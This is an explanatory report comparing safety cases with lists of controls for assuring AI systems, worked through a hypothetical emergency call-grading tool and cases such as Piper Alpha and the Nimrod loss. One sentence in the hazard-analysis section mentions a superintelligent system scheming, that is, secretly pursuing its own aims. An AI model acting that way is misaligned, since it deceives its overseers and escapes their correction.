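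An independent team then tests the finished model on the verification data. If the team finds no misses in 3,000 calls, it can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided that the calls are a fair sample. The team can also use *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that the model has a certain property. Such proofs cover every case within their scope, but the scope may be narrow. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof that a model's answer stays the same when the pixels of one image change slightly gives little evidence of how the model will perform in rain.

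### From the component to the whole system

A model that passes these tests can still fail in the call centre, for instance because the centre's transcription software garbles words that were correct in the test transcripts. In the deployment stage, the provider tests the installed tool on realistic scenarios. It can also run the tool in "shadow", where the tool grades live calls but handlers still make the decisions. The provider lists the errors it expects and shows that the system can tolerate them. It also monitors whether its assumptions still hold and, for example, passes a call to a handler whenever the transcription is unreliable.

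*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. It reports that the whole process produces 34 items of evidence. AMLAS lists published examples on detecting wildfires from satellites and recommending treatment for sepsis. Ready-made arguments save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues caution that they can be dangerous when reused in the wrong setting. AMLAS leaves some claims for the provider to develop, including the claim that the test platform is representative of the real one.

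AMLAS mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and reward, using a delivery vehicle as an example. The data and training stages overlap in such systems because the reward developers choose affects which situations the vehicle explores, and so what data it learns from.

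The system's hazard analysis sets the component's requirements, and the top claim of the finished component argument then supports the claim that the whole system is safe. Test findings must also go back to the system's engineers. If testing shows that the model confuses strokes with drunkenness, they have to reassess the hazard and perhaps add a safeguard elsewhere. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) notes that the wider system may be a machine or a procedure such as sentencing. The wider system's safety argument covers redundancy, monitoring and meaningful human oversight, none of which a developer can establish by testing a model alone.

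### What the BIG argument adds

York researchers have since combined these parts into a broader structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). BIG stands for balanced (it considers safety alongside other ethical concerns), integrated (it joins the social and technical sides of assurance) and grounded (it keeps established safety principles, such as judging a system in its context).

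The structure places an ethics argument above the system safety argument, so safety is one of several principles, along with fairness, privacy and transparency. The provider has to deal openly with conflicts between them. The call centre might want to delete recordings after a month to protect callers' privacy. But the provider needs old recordings to check the tool's grades against what later happened to the patients, so deleting them would weaken the evidence for safety. A provider that argued only about safety would treat the recordings purely as useful data.

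The BIG argument also covers general-purpose models. Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS mainly addresses traditional machine learning, not large language models. If the call-grading tool ran on a language model bought from another company, the tool's provider would not have chosen the training data and could not complete AMLAS's data stage as written. The BIG argument therefore has one module for the general-purpose model and another for how the provider adapts it to a specific purpose. Researchers have begun to write templates for the first module. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* places the safety argument for letting a model look up documents, such as medical protocols, in the second.

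This division helps show who must supply which evidence, but it doesn't ensure that they can supply it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supplier of a language model may update it outside the system owner's control. The call centre could then be relying on a safety case for a model it no longer uses.

### The argument written out

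The table sets out the argument for the call-grading tool, assuming that the provider trained its own model. Claims 3 to 7 support Claim 2, which supports Claim 1. The assumptions are marked A1 to A10.

| Claim | Support | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** The risk that the tool poses to callers is acceptable | Claim 2, and a similar claim about false alarms | **A1:** The hazard list (missed emergencies and ambulances tied up by false alarms) leaves out nothing that matters. **A2:** A tool that meets both criteria is acceptably safe. |
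| **2.** The installed tool misses at most 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls | Claims 3 to 7 | **A3:** The hazard analysis gave the tool the right requirements, and no other part of the system delays calls that the tool grades urgent. |
| **3.** The requirements for the model capture what Claim 2 means | Review by emergency doctors; simulated calls | **A4:** Noise, accent, line quality and type of caller are the only conditions that significantly affect accuracy. |
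| **4.** The data are good enough | Data requirements; checks on all three data sets | **A5:** The labels are correct. **A6:** The test calls are a fair sample of the calls the centre will receive. |
| **5.** The developers trained the model soundly | Development log; internal test results | **A7:** The log records every choice that affected the result. |
| **6.** The trained model meets its requirement on misses | No misses in 3,000 life-threatening calls | **A8:** The developers had not seen the test calls, and no two calls came from the same incident. |
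| **7.** The model performs as well in the centre as in the tests | Scenario tests; shadow run; monitoring plan | **A9:** The phone lines and transcription software match those in the tests and stay that way. **A10:** Monitoring reveals any change in time for staff to act. |

The result a provider would be most likely to advertise, 3,000 calls without a miss, directly supports only Claim 6. The provider can replace some assumptions with supported claims. For example, records of who opened the test files would support much of A8. A1, A4 and A6 are harder to justify because each depends on a list or sample leaving out nothing important, which is especially hard to show for a system that learned from data. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, include untreated hazards and insufficient test coverage among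 the reasons to doubt a case. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) expect extensions to current methods to go only "some way" towards reducing the gaps in such arguments.

No test of the tool could establish A2. The provider has to explain why 1 miss in 1,000 is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving acceptance criteria from an existing system, existing standards or the views of people who know the setting, including users. The justification is usually an absolute threshold, a comparison, or an argument that nobody could practicably reduce the risk further.

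### An absolute threshold

A threshold states how often the system may fail, whatever the alternatives. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a precise version of this test. Let P(*i*) be the probability that a particular call *i* occurs in use. The tool passes if

(sum of P(*i*) over life-threatening calls graded urgent) ÷ (sum of P(*i*) over all life-threatening calls) ≥ 0.999.

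Nobody knows P(*i*) for every possible call, so the provider substitutes the failure rate it measured, which is 0 ÷ 3,000. This treats every test call as equally likely to occur, which can make the result badly wrong if the sample is skewed. Suppose 1 in 10 real emergencies involves a bystander calling from a noisy street, the tool misses 1 in 50 of these calls, and the test set contains none of them. These calls alone would produce 2 misses per 1,000 emergencies, twice the limit, despite the perfect test result.

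As with the recruitment tool, an acceptable average can hide failures concentrated in one group. Burton suggests also limiting successive errors or requiring errors to be spread evenly across types of input. A figure that seemed reasonable for one centre may need a fresh justification for a whole country, because a hundred centres of this size could all meet the criterion and together miss 200 life-threatening calls a year.

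### Comparison with people or an existing system

A provider can argue that the new system is at least as safe as what it replaces, instead of defending a specific risk figure. Dong and colleagues propose using an established principle called "globally at least equivalent", with human performance or a system without AI as the benchmark. "Globally" refers to the overall risk, so a gain on one hazard can offset a loss on another. A tool that recognises more heart attacks than handlers do but fewer strokes might therefore still pass.

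A fair comparison needs a suitable human benchmark, and both sides need the same cases, the same information and realistic working conditions. Hawkins and colleagues describe a test of a model that decides how urgently patients with retinal disease need referral. The model graded urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one of the eight specialists who took part did so 20 times. But the guidance warns that human performance may vary too much for a single comparison to suffice. A provider could make almost any tool look good by comparing it with the weakest human performer. Paterson and colleagues' "careful and competent" driver is a more demanding benchmark than an average driver.

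The comparison can become circular when there is no *ground truth*, meaning no independent record of the right answer. Suppose a centre received 1,000 life-threatening calls last year, and its handlers recognised 990 and graded the other 10 non-urgent. If the provider takes its labels from the handlers' grades, only 990 calls are labelled life-threatening. A tool trained on these labels may learn to miss the same 10 calls. If it does, it will score no misses in 990, although its true rate is 10 per 1,000, ten times the limit. The handlers will also score perfectly, since the provider is marking them against their own answers. A better tool that recognised all 1,000 emergencies would be marked as raising 10 false alarms.

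Hospital records would reveal some of these errors, but not those involving patients who recovered at home. A panel of doctors could review the calls, although the result may depend on how the panel decides. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled images first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors when measured against the labels from the discussions than against those from the majority vote.

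Lee and colleagues observe that many AI systems are judged against people or older systems that nobody formally certified. Evaluators may then have to rely on substitutes for ground truth, such as expert consensus or risk scores. Such a comparison can show that replacing the handlers adds no risk, but it doesn't make the existing risk acceptable, since the public may have tolerated the old miss rate only because no one had measured it.

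### Reduction as far as practicable

The third kind of justification is the British ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The provider must list the further safeguards it considered, estimate what each would cost and what it would prevent, and justify each rejection. This can require more of the provider than meeting a threshold does.

Suppose the call-grading tool just meets its criterion, with 2 misses a year. A simple rule that sends any call containing "not breathing" to a handler would cost €5,000 a year and catch a quarter of the misses, or €10,000 per miss prevented. The provider should almost certainly add it, even though the tool already meets its criterion. Alternatively, nurses could immediately read the transcript of every call graded non-urgent. At €3 each for about 78,000 calls, this would cost about €235,000 a year and, if it caught half the misses, prevent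 one. The provider would have to pay for the nurses unless it could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm from a missed emergency.

The upper limit on risk still applies, so a tool that missed 1 emergency in 20 could be unfit for use even if nobody knew how to build a better one. The argument also depends on how hard the provider looked for safeguards, because a provider that never thought of the "not breathing" rule could honestly report that it had taken every practicable measure it knew of.

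## Do safety cases show more than lists of controls?

This provider never thought of the rule "send every call containing 'not breathing' to a handler". After studying enough missed emergencies, a committee of ambulance services could have put it on a standard's list of controls, and an assessor would then have noticed within minutes that the tool lacked it. A safety case covers only the hazards and safeguards its author thinks of. But a tool can have every control on a list and still miss too many emergencies.

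### Three lists for one tool

The provider would probably start with lists of controls that apply to every kind of AI. One is in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage AI. The annex has 38 controls under 9 objectives, including 9 on the AI life cycle, 5 on data and 4 on assessing impacts, according to the website RiskProfs. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, "regardless of size, type and nature", according to the official summary in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). An organisation may leave out a control if it gives a reason.

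The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It groups desirable outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST says the framework is not a checklist and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. An assessor can still go through the outcomes one at a time, however.

Europe's list of controls is EN 18286, a standard for the quality management systems that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act. According to the policy database Digital Policy Alert, it took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard are presumed to conform to Article 17, but this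 presumption does not extend to Article 9, which covers residual risk.

ISO/IEC 42001 has no such legal effect. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a post about the draft European standard, adamleonsmith says the EU's AI Office found ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the Act. He adds that ISO/IEC 42001 lets providers choose arbitrarily from a list of controls, which a harmonised standard may not do.

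The table applies ten items from these lists to the call-grading tool. The European items come from CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286*.

| List | Item | What the provider shows | Result | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Defined roles and responsibilities | A named medical director is responsible for the tool | Pass | Whether the director could stop a release |
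| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process for assessing impacts | An assessment of missed emergencies and false alarms | Pass | Whether there are other hazards |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Data quality | Data requirements and records of checks | Pass | Whether the test calls resemble future calls |
| NIST | Documented limits on use outside tested conditions | A list of the noise levels, accents, phone lines and callers tested | Pass | Whether some other condition matters |
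| NIST | Documented residual risks | A statement that the tool may miss up to 1 emergency in 1,000 | Pass | Whether that is acceptable |
| NIST | System shown to be safe, with residual risk within tolerance | The test report | Depends on the argument | Whether the test report justifies the conclusion |
| CEN-CENELEC | Risk management system for the whole life cycle | A manual and minutes of risk meetings | Pass | Whether the meetings found the right risks |
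| CEN-CENELEC | Complete and unambiguous requirements | A signed review | Pass on paper | Whether the requirements really are complete |
| CEN-CENELEC | Acceptance limits for test results | A limit of 1 miss in 1,000, set in advance, and no misses in 3,000 calls | Pass | Whether 1 in 1,000 is the right limit |
| CEN-CENELEC | Monitoring after release | A monitoring plan and system logs | Pass | Whether staff would notice a rise in misses in time |

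### Why a full set of passes is not enough

A tool can pass these checks and still pose an unacceptable risk. Suppose that 60 of the centre's 2,000 life-threatening calls each year come from people who need an interpreter. The handler spends the first minute finding one, so the transcript that the tool grades contains almost nothing about the patient. The tool misses 1 in 6 of these calls, or 10 a year. Even if it misses no others, it misses 5 emergencies per 1,000, five times the limit. The centre stores interpreted calls in a separate archive, so the test set included none of them.

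Nothing in the "Result" column changes. The medical director is still responsible, the data still meet the written requirements, and the tool still missed none of its 3,000 test calls.

Passing checks on a list of controls proves that the risk is acceptable only if any system with those controls would be safe enough. That assumption can hold for a narrow class of products, such as kettles. It isn't reasonable for a standard that covers every organisation using AI, because the same 38 controls apply to a company that recommends films and to one that decides who gets an ambulance.

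The NIST item on safety is different because it states the conclusion that the system has been shown to be safe and its residual risk is within tolerance. If that is true, the risk is acceptable by the organisation's own standard. But an assessor can't verify the item just by confirming that a test report exists. Someone has to explain why the report supports the conclusion, which means writing at least a short safety case.

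Adding more tests to a list doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act into controls, which cover matters such as governance and documentation, and tests, which provide empirical evidence about how a system behaves. Yet several of the tests are worded as questions about whether an activity took place. For example, the assessor confirms that "mechanisms are in place" to detect changes in the data, or examines whether anyone conducted adversarial testing. A provider could answer yes to the second question even if the system failed every adversarial test.

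CEN-CENELEC's draft has a similar limitation. It requires numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting test results, but the provider chooses them. It also requires the provider to keep reviewing each system so that its risks remain acceptable, "as determined by the provider's AI risk management system". An auditor therefore doesn't have to form a view on the risk to find that a provider followed its own procedure.

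The safety case for the same tool would also reach a false conclusion, because the interpreted calls break its assumptions that only noise, accent, line quality and type of caller significantly affect accuracy, and that the test calls are a fair sample. But a handler who reads the first assumption may well ask about interpreted calls, while an entry reading "data quality: pass" gives her little reason to, though her question helps only if the provider has to answer it.

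### What lists do better

A list written by people who know ambulance work could have caught the interpreter problem without a safety case. It would need only one line, "test on interpreted calls", added after the problem had caused harm at another service. The next provider would have to run the test even if nobody there had ever heard an interpreted call. A good list lets providers learn from the experience of the whole industry, including accidents that individual companies would prefer not to discuss.

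Lists are also easy to audit when their items are specific. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 days if they involve critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone has died, and 15 days otherwise. An auditor can check this by comparing two dates. A structured argument about prompt reporting would take longer to write and read, and would add nothing.

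Specific list items also let regulators compare companies. If every provider has to report its miss rate on the same set of 500 interpreted calls, a regulator can rank the results. Safety cases are harder to compare because each provider chooses its own claims, evidence and assumptions. But general AI lists lose much of this advantage when they let each provider set its own acceptance limits.

Finally, a company can't easily argue its way out of a requirement on a list. A provider that wants to save money can write three plausible pages on why its tool doesn't need to pass unclear calls to a human, and an overworked assessor may accept them. If a list requires this function, the assessor only has to check whether the tool has it. This matters most when the provider has a strong commercial interest in the outcome and knows far more about the system than the regulator does.

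The European draft allows other measures but requires an argument for them. A provider that uses harmonised standards only has to document which legal requirements it has met that way. If it uses another technical solution, or if the standard doesn't fully cover a requirement, it must justify its measures and give objective evidence that it meets the requirement.

### Controls as evidence in an argument

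A provider can also use a list of controls and a safety case together throughout the lifecycle, by treating each control as evidence for a particular claim in the safety case. Buscemi and colleagues call controls and tests complementary, because controls establish who is accountable and make decisions traceable, while tests show how the system behaves. A safety case can connect the two by stating what each contributes to the conclusion that the risk is acceptable.

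With a list of controls, the tool passes if it has the safeguard that transfers a call to a handler whenever the transcription is unreliable. The safety case uses that safeguard to support the claim that the installed tool misses at most 1 life-threatening call in 1,000, so the provider has to show how well the safeguard works.

Suppose the transcription fails on 4% of life-threatening calls, or 80 a year, and the safeguard catches 95% of these failures. The tool then grades the other 4 calls from garbled text. If it misses half of them, it misses 2 a year, which is the most the centre allows. The provider would have to improve the safeguard or show that the tool made no other misses, even though the item on the list had always been marked as a pass.

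This arrangement also helps when a control fails. If an audit finds that nobody has read the monitoring reports since March, a list shows one failed item among many. In the safety case, the same finding undermines the assumption that monitoring reveals changes in time for staff to act, which visibly weakens the claim about performance in the call centre. The provider then has to decide whether the tool can stay in use.

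A safety case's argument can also help a provider find controls that do little to reduce risk. If the provider can't connect a required training course or committee to any claim about risk, it may serve another good purpose, such as legal accountability, or it may be wasted effort. But the provider shouldn't drop a control just because it can't think of the reason for it, since the people who wrote the list may have known about an accident that the provider doesn't.

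A safety case adds work because somebody has to maintain it, the list of controls, and the links between them. For a low-risk system with well-known hazards, the list alone may be a better use of an engineer's time.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

The argument for moving from lists of controls to safety cases relies heavily on the Piper Alpha disaster. The North Sea oil platform exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry, led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, traced the first explosion to a pump that the night shift started without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve.

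The platform's control for this situation was a permit-to-work system, in which written permits were supposed to show operators which equipment was out of service. An assessor with a list of controls would have found the system in place, but workers did not follow it reliably. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and had not uncovered the problem. Cullen's 1990 report concluded that such inspections were too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

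Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, showing that it had identified the major hazards on its platform and had an adequate system for managing them. The government made this compulsory in 1992.

The effect of the safety cases is hard to isolate because so much changed at once. Cullen made 106 recommendations. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Separate rules required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines, because oil and gas from neighbouring platforms had fed the fire on Piper Alpha. Any of these changes could have prevented later deaths, and no British platforms stayed under the old rules for comparison.

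Later evaluations disagree less than they seem to. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the House of Commons Energy and Climate Change Committee concluded in 2011 that Britain's regulatory regime was better than the one the American rig had operated under. The committee compared regulatory systems using testimony, so its conclusion doesn't show how much safety cases reduced the accident rate.

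Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations for its *Key Programme 3*. Inspectors found wide variation in the condition of equipment and in how well companies maintained the parts most important for safety. Senior managers often made poor use of the information they had about these problems. These installations were required to have safety cases, so an accepted case did not guarantee that the safeguards it described worked. To check that, inspectors still needed a list of valves and pumps to test.

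### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how badly a safety case can fail. On 2 September 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked into a compartment and touched a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ involved as an independent adviser.

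Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had become a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to its customer. The hazard log had an entry for the compartment where the fire started, but the analysts missed the danger from the duct. The failure was therefore in analysing a listed hazard as well as in searching for hazards.

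Haddon-Cave blamed much of the failure on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The people writing the safety case expected to confirm this, so they had little reason to look hard for evidence against it.

This is strong evidence that a structured argument, an official process and an independent adviser don't ensure that anyone examines the risk properly. It is weaker evidence against safety cases themselves, because Haddon-Cave thought a competent one would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases". He wanted the people who operated a system to write them, in language its users could understand.

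A list might also have prevented the accident. The review treated putting the duct near possible fuel leaks as a design flaw, and existing knowledge of aviation safety was enough to see why. A rule such as "no exposed hot duct where fuel can collect" would have given an inspector something definite to look for in that compartment, though the inspector would still have needed to open the panel and check.

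### What happened in health care

Some evidence comes from health care organisations that were trying safety cases for the first time. *Using Safety Cases in Industry and Healthcare* (2012), a review for the British charity the Health Foundation, found that safety cases were well established in several British industries but that evidence of their effectiveness was limited.

After reviewing six industries, Sujan and colleagues suggested that health care providers should use safety cases mainly to set out and understand their risks. They were less confident about using safety cases to prove to a regulator that care was acceptably safe, because hospitals had less experience of systematic safety management than nuclear operators or airlines. They also reported criticism that safety cases had sometimes encouraged a tick-box approach. A hospital could then pay for a safety case that has the same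 main weakness as a list of controls.

The most detailed evidence comes from a Health Foundation programme in which clinical teams wrote safety cases for parts of their own service. In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati and colleagues analysed 13 of these cases and 143 interviews. Writing the cases helped teams find hazards, including some previously hidden, but it took skills and time that the hospitals lacked. Staff could not fix every problem they found. Some hazards originated outside the clinical team and were beyond even the hospital board's control.

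As a result, senior managers faced an awkward choice between spending money on a risk that a safety case had predicted and spending it on a problem that had already injured patients. A list of national requirements would have settled some of those decisions, though not necessarily well.

The study supports the claim that writing a safety case can help people understand a system. It had no comparison group using a good list of controls, so it can't show how many of the same hazards a list would have uncovered. It also didn't establish that patients were safer afterwards.

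### Do AI developers check their controls against outcomes?

AI developers have only begun to use safety cases. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025 update) notes that several leading developers refer to safety cases in their risk management frameworks. It describes adoption as limited and the suitability of safety cases for general-purpose AI as contested.

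*How are AI developers managing risks?*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), analyses voluntary reports from 20 organisations on how they followed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. The G7 countries agreed this code for developers of advanced AI. Most of the organisations combined numerical measures with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world. This finding applies to both safety cases and lists of controls.

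The sample is small, and because the organisations chose to take part, it probably includes some of the more conscientious developers. However, a company may check outcomes without mentioning it in a voluntary report. Bengio and colleagues cite other research that similarly found that even leading companies with formal safety frameworks often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

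For the call centre, checking outcomes would mean matching each call to the patient's hospital record and counting the emergencies that the tool had graded non-urgent. If the tool repeatedly missed emergencies in calls made through an interpreter, the provider would learn that its data were unrepresentative, regardless of what it had documented. A list of controls can require this work, as CEN-CENELEC's draft does when it requires providers to track the effectiveness of their risk measures through indicators and feedback, including from the people affected. A safety case can go further by stating in advance which result would make the provider withdraw its claim, but both approaches depend on someone collecting the records.

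### Is there a direct comparison?

NASA commissioned Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill to examine whether assurance cases do what their supporters expect. Their report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), drew on more than 50 published sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It gives the evidence, counter-evidence and caveats for each of seven claimed benefits, one of which is that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods.

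Much of that evidence came from practitioners' experience, which can explain how a method helps but is a poor guide to how often it does. People who have spent years writing assurance cases are also likely to think well of them. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer and critic of the method, had also found in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or advice on how to write one, without data on whether safety cases worked.

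There appears to be no published controlled comparison of safety cases and lists of controls, so two possible benefits remain unmeasured. Writing a safety case may lead engineers to find and fix hazards, as it did for some of the hospital teams, and the finished document may help a regulator tell a safe system from an unsafe one. The Nimrod safety case did neither, but a method could provide one benefit without the other. For instance, engineers could learn a great deal from writing a document that no regulator could follow.

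Researchers could test the second benefit with a fairly small experiment. They could plant ten known flaws in a system like the call-grading tool, such as a test set without interpreted calls. They would then give a safety case to a randomly chosen half of the assessors and a completed list of controls to the other half, and give everyone the same test reports. The researchers would count the flaws each group found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it spent. For a fair comparison, they would need to test a list written by specialists in emergency care as well as one from a general AI standard.

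It would be much harder to find out which format leads to fewer deaths. Disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha are so rare that two groups of platforms could operate for decades under different rules without a meaningful difference in results. A call centre has more frequent failures, but at 2 misses a year, researchers would still have to compare many centres to distinguish a real improvement from luck.

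## Which completeness assumptions fail for learning systems?

The call-grading tool that missed 1 in 6 interpreted calls had a plausible safety case and passed almost every control. The safety case and the control results were both misleading because somebody had treated an incomplete list of conditions as complete. A *completeness assumption* is a premise that a list of hazards, requirements, conditions or tests leaves out nothing that matters. A safety case for a learning system usually depends on six such assumptions. Engineers made the same assumptions about kettles, lifts and aircraft, where they rarely caused problems.

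The car industry met this problem early. Its main standard for electronic faults, ISO 26262, assumes that a car's intended function is safe and deals with faults that make the car depart from it. That works for a brake controller, but a camera system can be free of faults and still mistake a pedestrian in low sun for background. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers harm from systems that work as built. It notes that the causes, such as failing to perceive the surroundings correctly, are particularly relevant to machine learning.

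### All hazards have been identified

A machine designer can start from a published list of hazard types, such as the one in the machinery standard EN ISO 12100, and add whatever went wrong with earlier models. The machine does one job, and most of the ways it can hurt someone involve heat, electricity or moving parts. The designer may still miss a hazard, but probably not a serious one.

A learning system often takes over work that people did using their judgement, in settings its designers don't control. Lee and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all of an AI system's hazards before operation, because developers discover some capabilities and risks only when they test the system in conditions similar to real use.

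*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that San Francisco's emergency services counted at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, a figure the fire department later raised to 74. Often the car hadn't driven dangerously. It might have stopped because it couldn't handle a situation, which made a crash less likely but delayed the emergency crew. The safeguard against crashes had created another hazard, which an analysis that looked only for crashes would have missed. Nobody definitively linked any of these incidents to an injury, so the count shows that the hazard was real but doesn't measure the harm it did.

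Tests of AI models also focus on familiar risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) analysed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 33 addressed risks that researchers anticipate but don't yet understand well. Only 2 addressed entirely unforeseen behaviour, but it is hard to write a test for something nobody has thought of. The shortage of tests for anticipated risks is more worrying because researchers have already identified those risks.

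*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a more systematic way to search for hazards, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, which aviation engineers use widely. Analysts draw a diagram of what controls what, list the control actions, and ask how each could cause harm if it were missing, unwanted or badly timed. In the call centre, the main control action is the grade that the tool gives after one minute. Analysts who ask how a grade could come too early would quickly think of calls in which nobody describes the patient until the second minute, such as interpreted calls.

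Such a search makes omissions less likely, but analysts can ask only about the actions in their diagram, and they answer from their own experience. They may also disagree about what counts as a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases for the most advanced models focus on catastrophic capabilities. It asks whether a badly specified goal is a hazard by itself, or only when a superintelligent system is also scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims).

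### The requirements capture safe behaviour

"Cut the power when the water boils" specifies almost everything a designer wants from a kettle's switch, but an instruction like "drive safely past a school" leaves nearly all of the intended behaviour undefined. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traces this gap between intended and specified behaviour to three causes: surroundings too complex and changeable to describe, a system too complex to predict, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. A conventional car avoids much of this gap because its driver supplies the judgement that the specification lacks.

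Training examples can stand in for a rule that nobody knows how to write, but Burton and colleagues argue that the developer still has to show that the learned behaviour matches an intention that nobody fully wrote down. In their example, a model might rate an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% likely in the next, although a person would see no difference between the frames.

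Conventionally programmed systems can have bad requirements too. Koopman and Widen mention an American recall of a driving system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Nothing in the system was broken, but a reviewer could have found that number and objected to it. A model trained on recordings of human drivers could learn the same behavior without anyone specifying a speed for a reviewer to check.

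A medical system called AI Clinician shows how much of an intention a specification can leave out. It advises doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Burton and colleagues, it uses 48 variables to assign each intensive-care patient to one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The intention is to cure the patient, but the specification is to choose actions that are likely to lead to higher-scoring states, judging only by the patient's present state. Since some fluid losses can't be recorded electronically, the system might recommend more fluid even when a doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged.

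The system's developers couldn't test its advice on patients, because bad advice might kill someone. Instead, they compared its recommendations with doctors' past decisions. To make the comparison, they had to model the doctors as also ignoring each patient's history, so the test left out some of the same things as the specification.

Burton proposes a partial repair. Instead of specifying the right output for every input, the developer sets limits that the system must respect whenever certain assumptions hold. In symbols, for every input *i*,

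A(*i*) ⇒ G(*i*, M(*i*)),

where A(*i*) means that the input meets the assumptions about the surroundings, M(*i*) is the system's output, and G is the guarantee. To turn "detect a pedestrian in the road" into a guarantee, the developer has to decide who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many frames in a row the system may get wrong.

This forces developers to make choices they might otherwise have left to the training data, but they can still forget a limit. Some choices also can't be settled by technical means alone. Human drivers sometimes cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, and a car that never does so could be hit from behind. Tests can show how often each policy leads to a crash, but a public authority has to decide how far a car may break traffic law to avoid one. *Safe AI* (2022) traces weaknesses in acceptance criteria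 to the same gap between intention and specification, so a system that passes its stated test may not be safe in the sense people meant.

### The operating conditions have been fully described

A safety claim applies only under stated conditions. For a vehicle, engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*. A pilot is supposed to keep a conventional aircraft out of extreme weather, but Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless car has to enforce its own limits and respond safely when something unforeseen suddenly pushes it outside them.

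In one example, cars using a driving automation system collided with emergency vehicles at least 14 times, causing 15 injuries and 1 death. In these crashes, the system did too little to stay within its operating conditions or to keep its human drivers attentive. The recall that followed concerned this common problem rather than one reproducible defect. Describing the operating conditions correctly would not have been enough to ensure safety.

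Learning makes operating conditions harder to describe. People describe them in words such as "rain" and "dusk", but a trained model may respond to a feature that nobody would think to mention, such as road texture. Adler and Klaes found related problems in ExamAI, a German project that examined AI in industrial machinery. For example, a safety function that uses an infrared camera to detect workers assumes that their body heat is visible through whatever they are wearing. Assumptions like this, which come from how a sensor works, can go unnoticed until someone writes out the argument.

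Adler and Klaes also discuss edge cases that engineers don't know about. A mobile robot in an open work yard may meet a kind of moving object that its designers never considered. It could then swerve exactly as specified and still hit someone.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that developers must explicitly evaluate the risk from known scenarios, then use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough.

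A developer can estimate this risk without naming the scenarios. Suppose test cars drive a million representative kilometres and have 12 dangerous moments, 9 in scenarios on the developer's list and 3 in scenarios nobody had listed. Unlisted scenarios therefore cause roughly 3 dangerous moments per million kilometres. The developer can add the three new scenarios to the list and improve the car, but has no reason to think they were the last.

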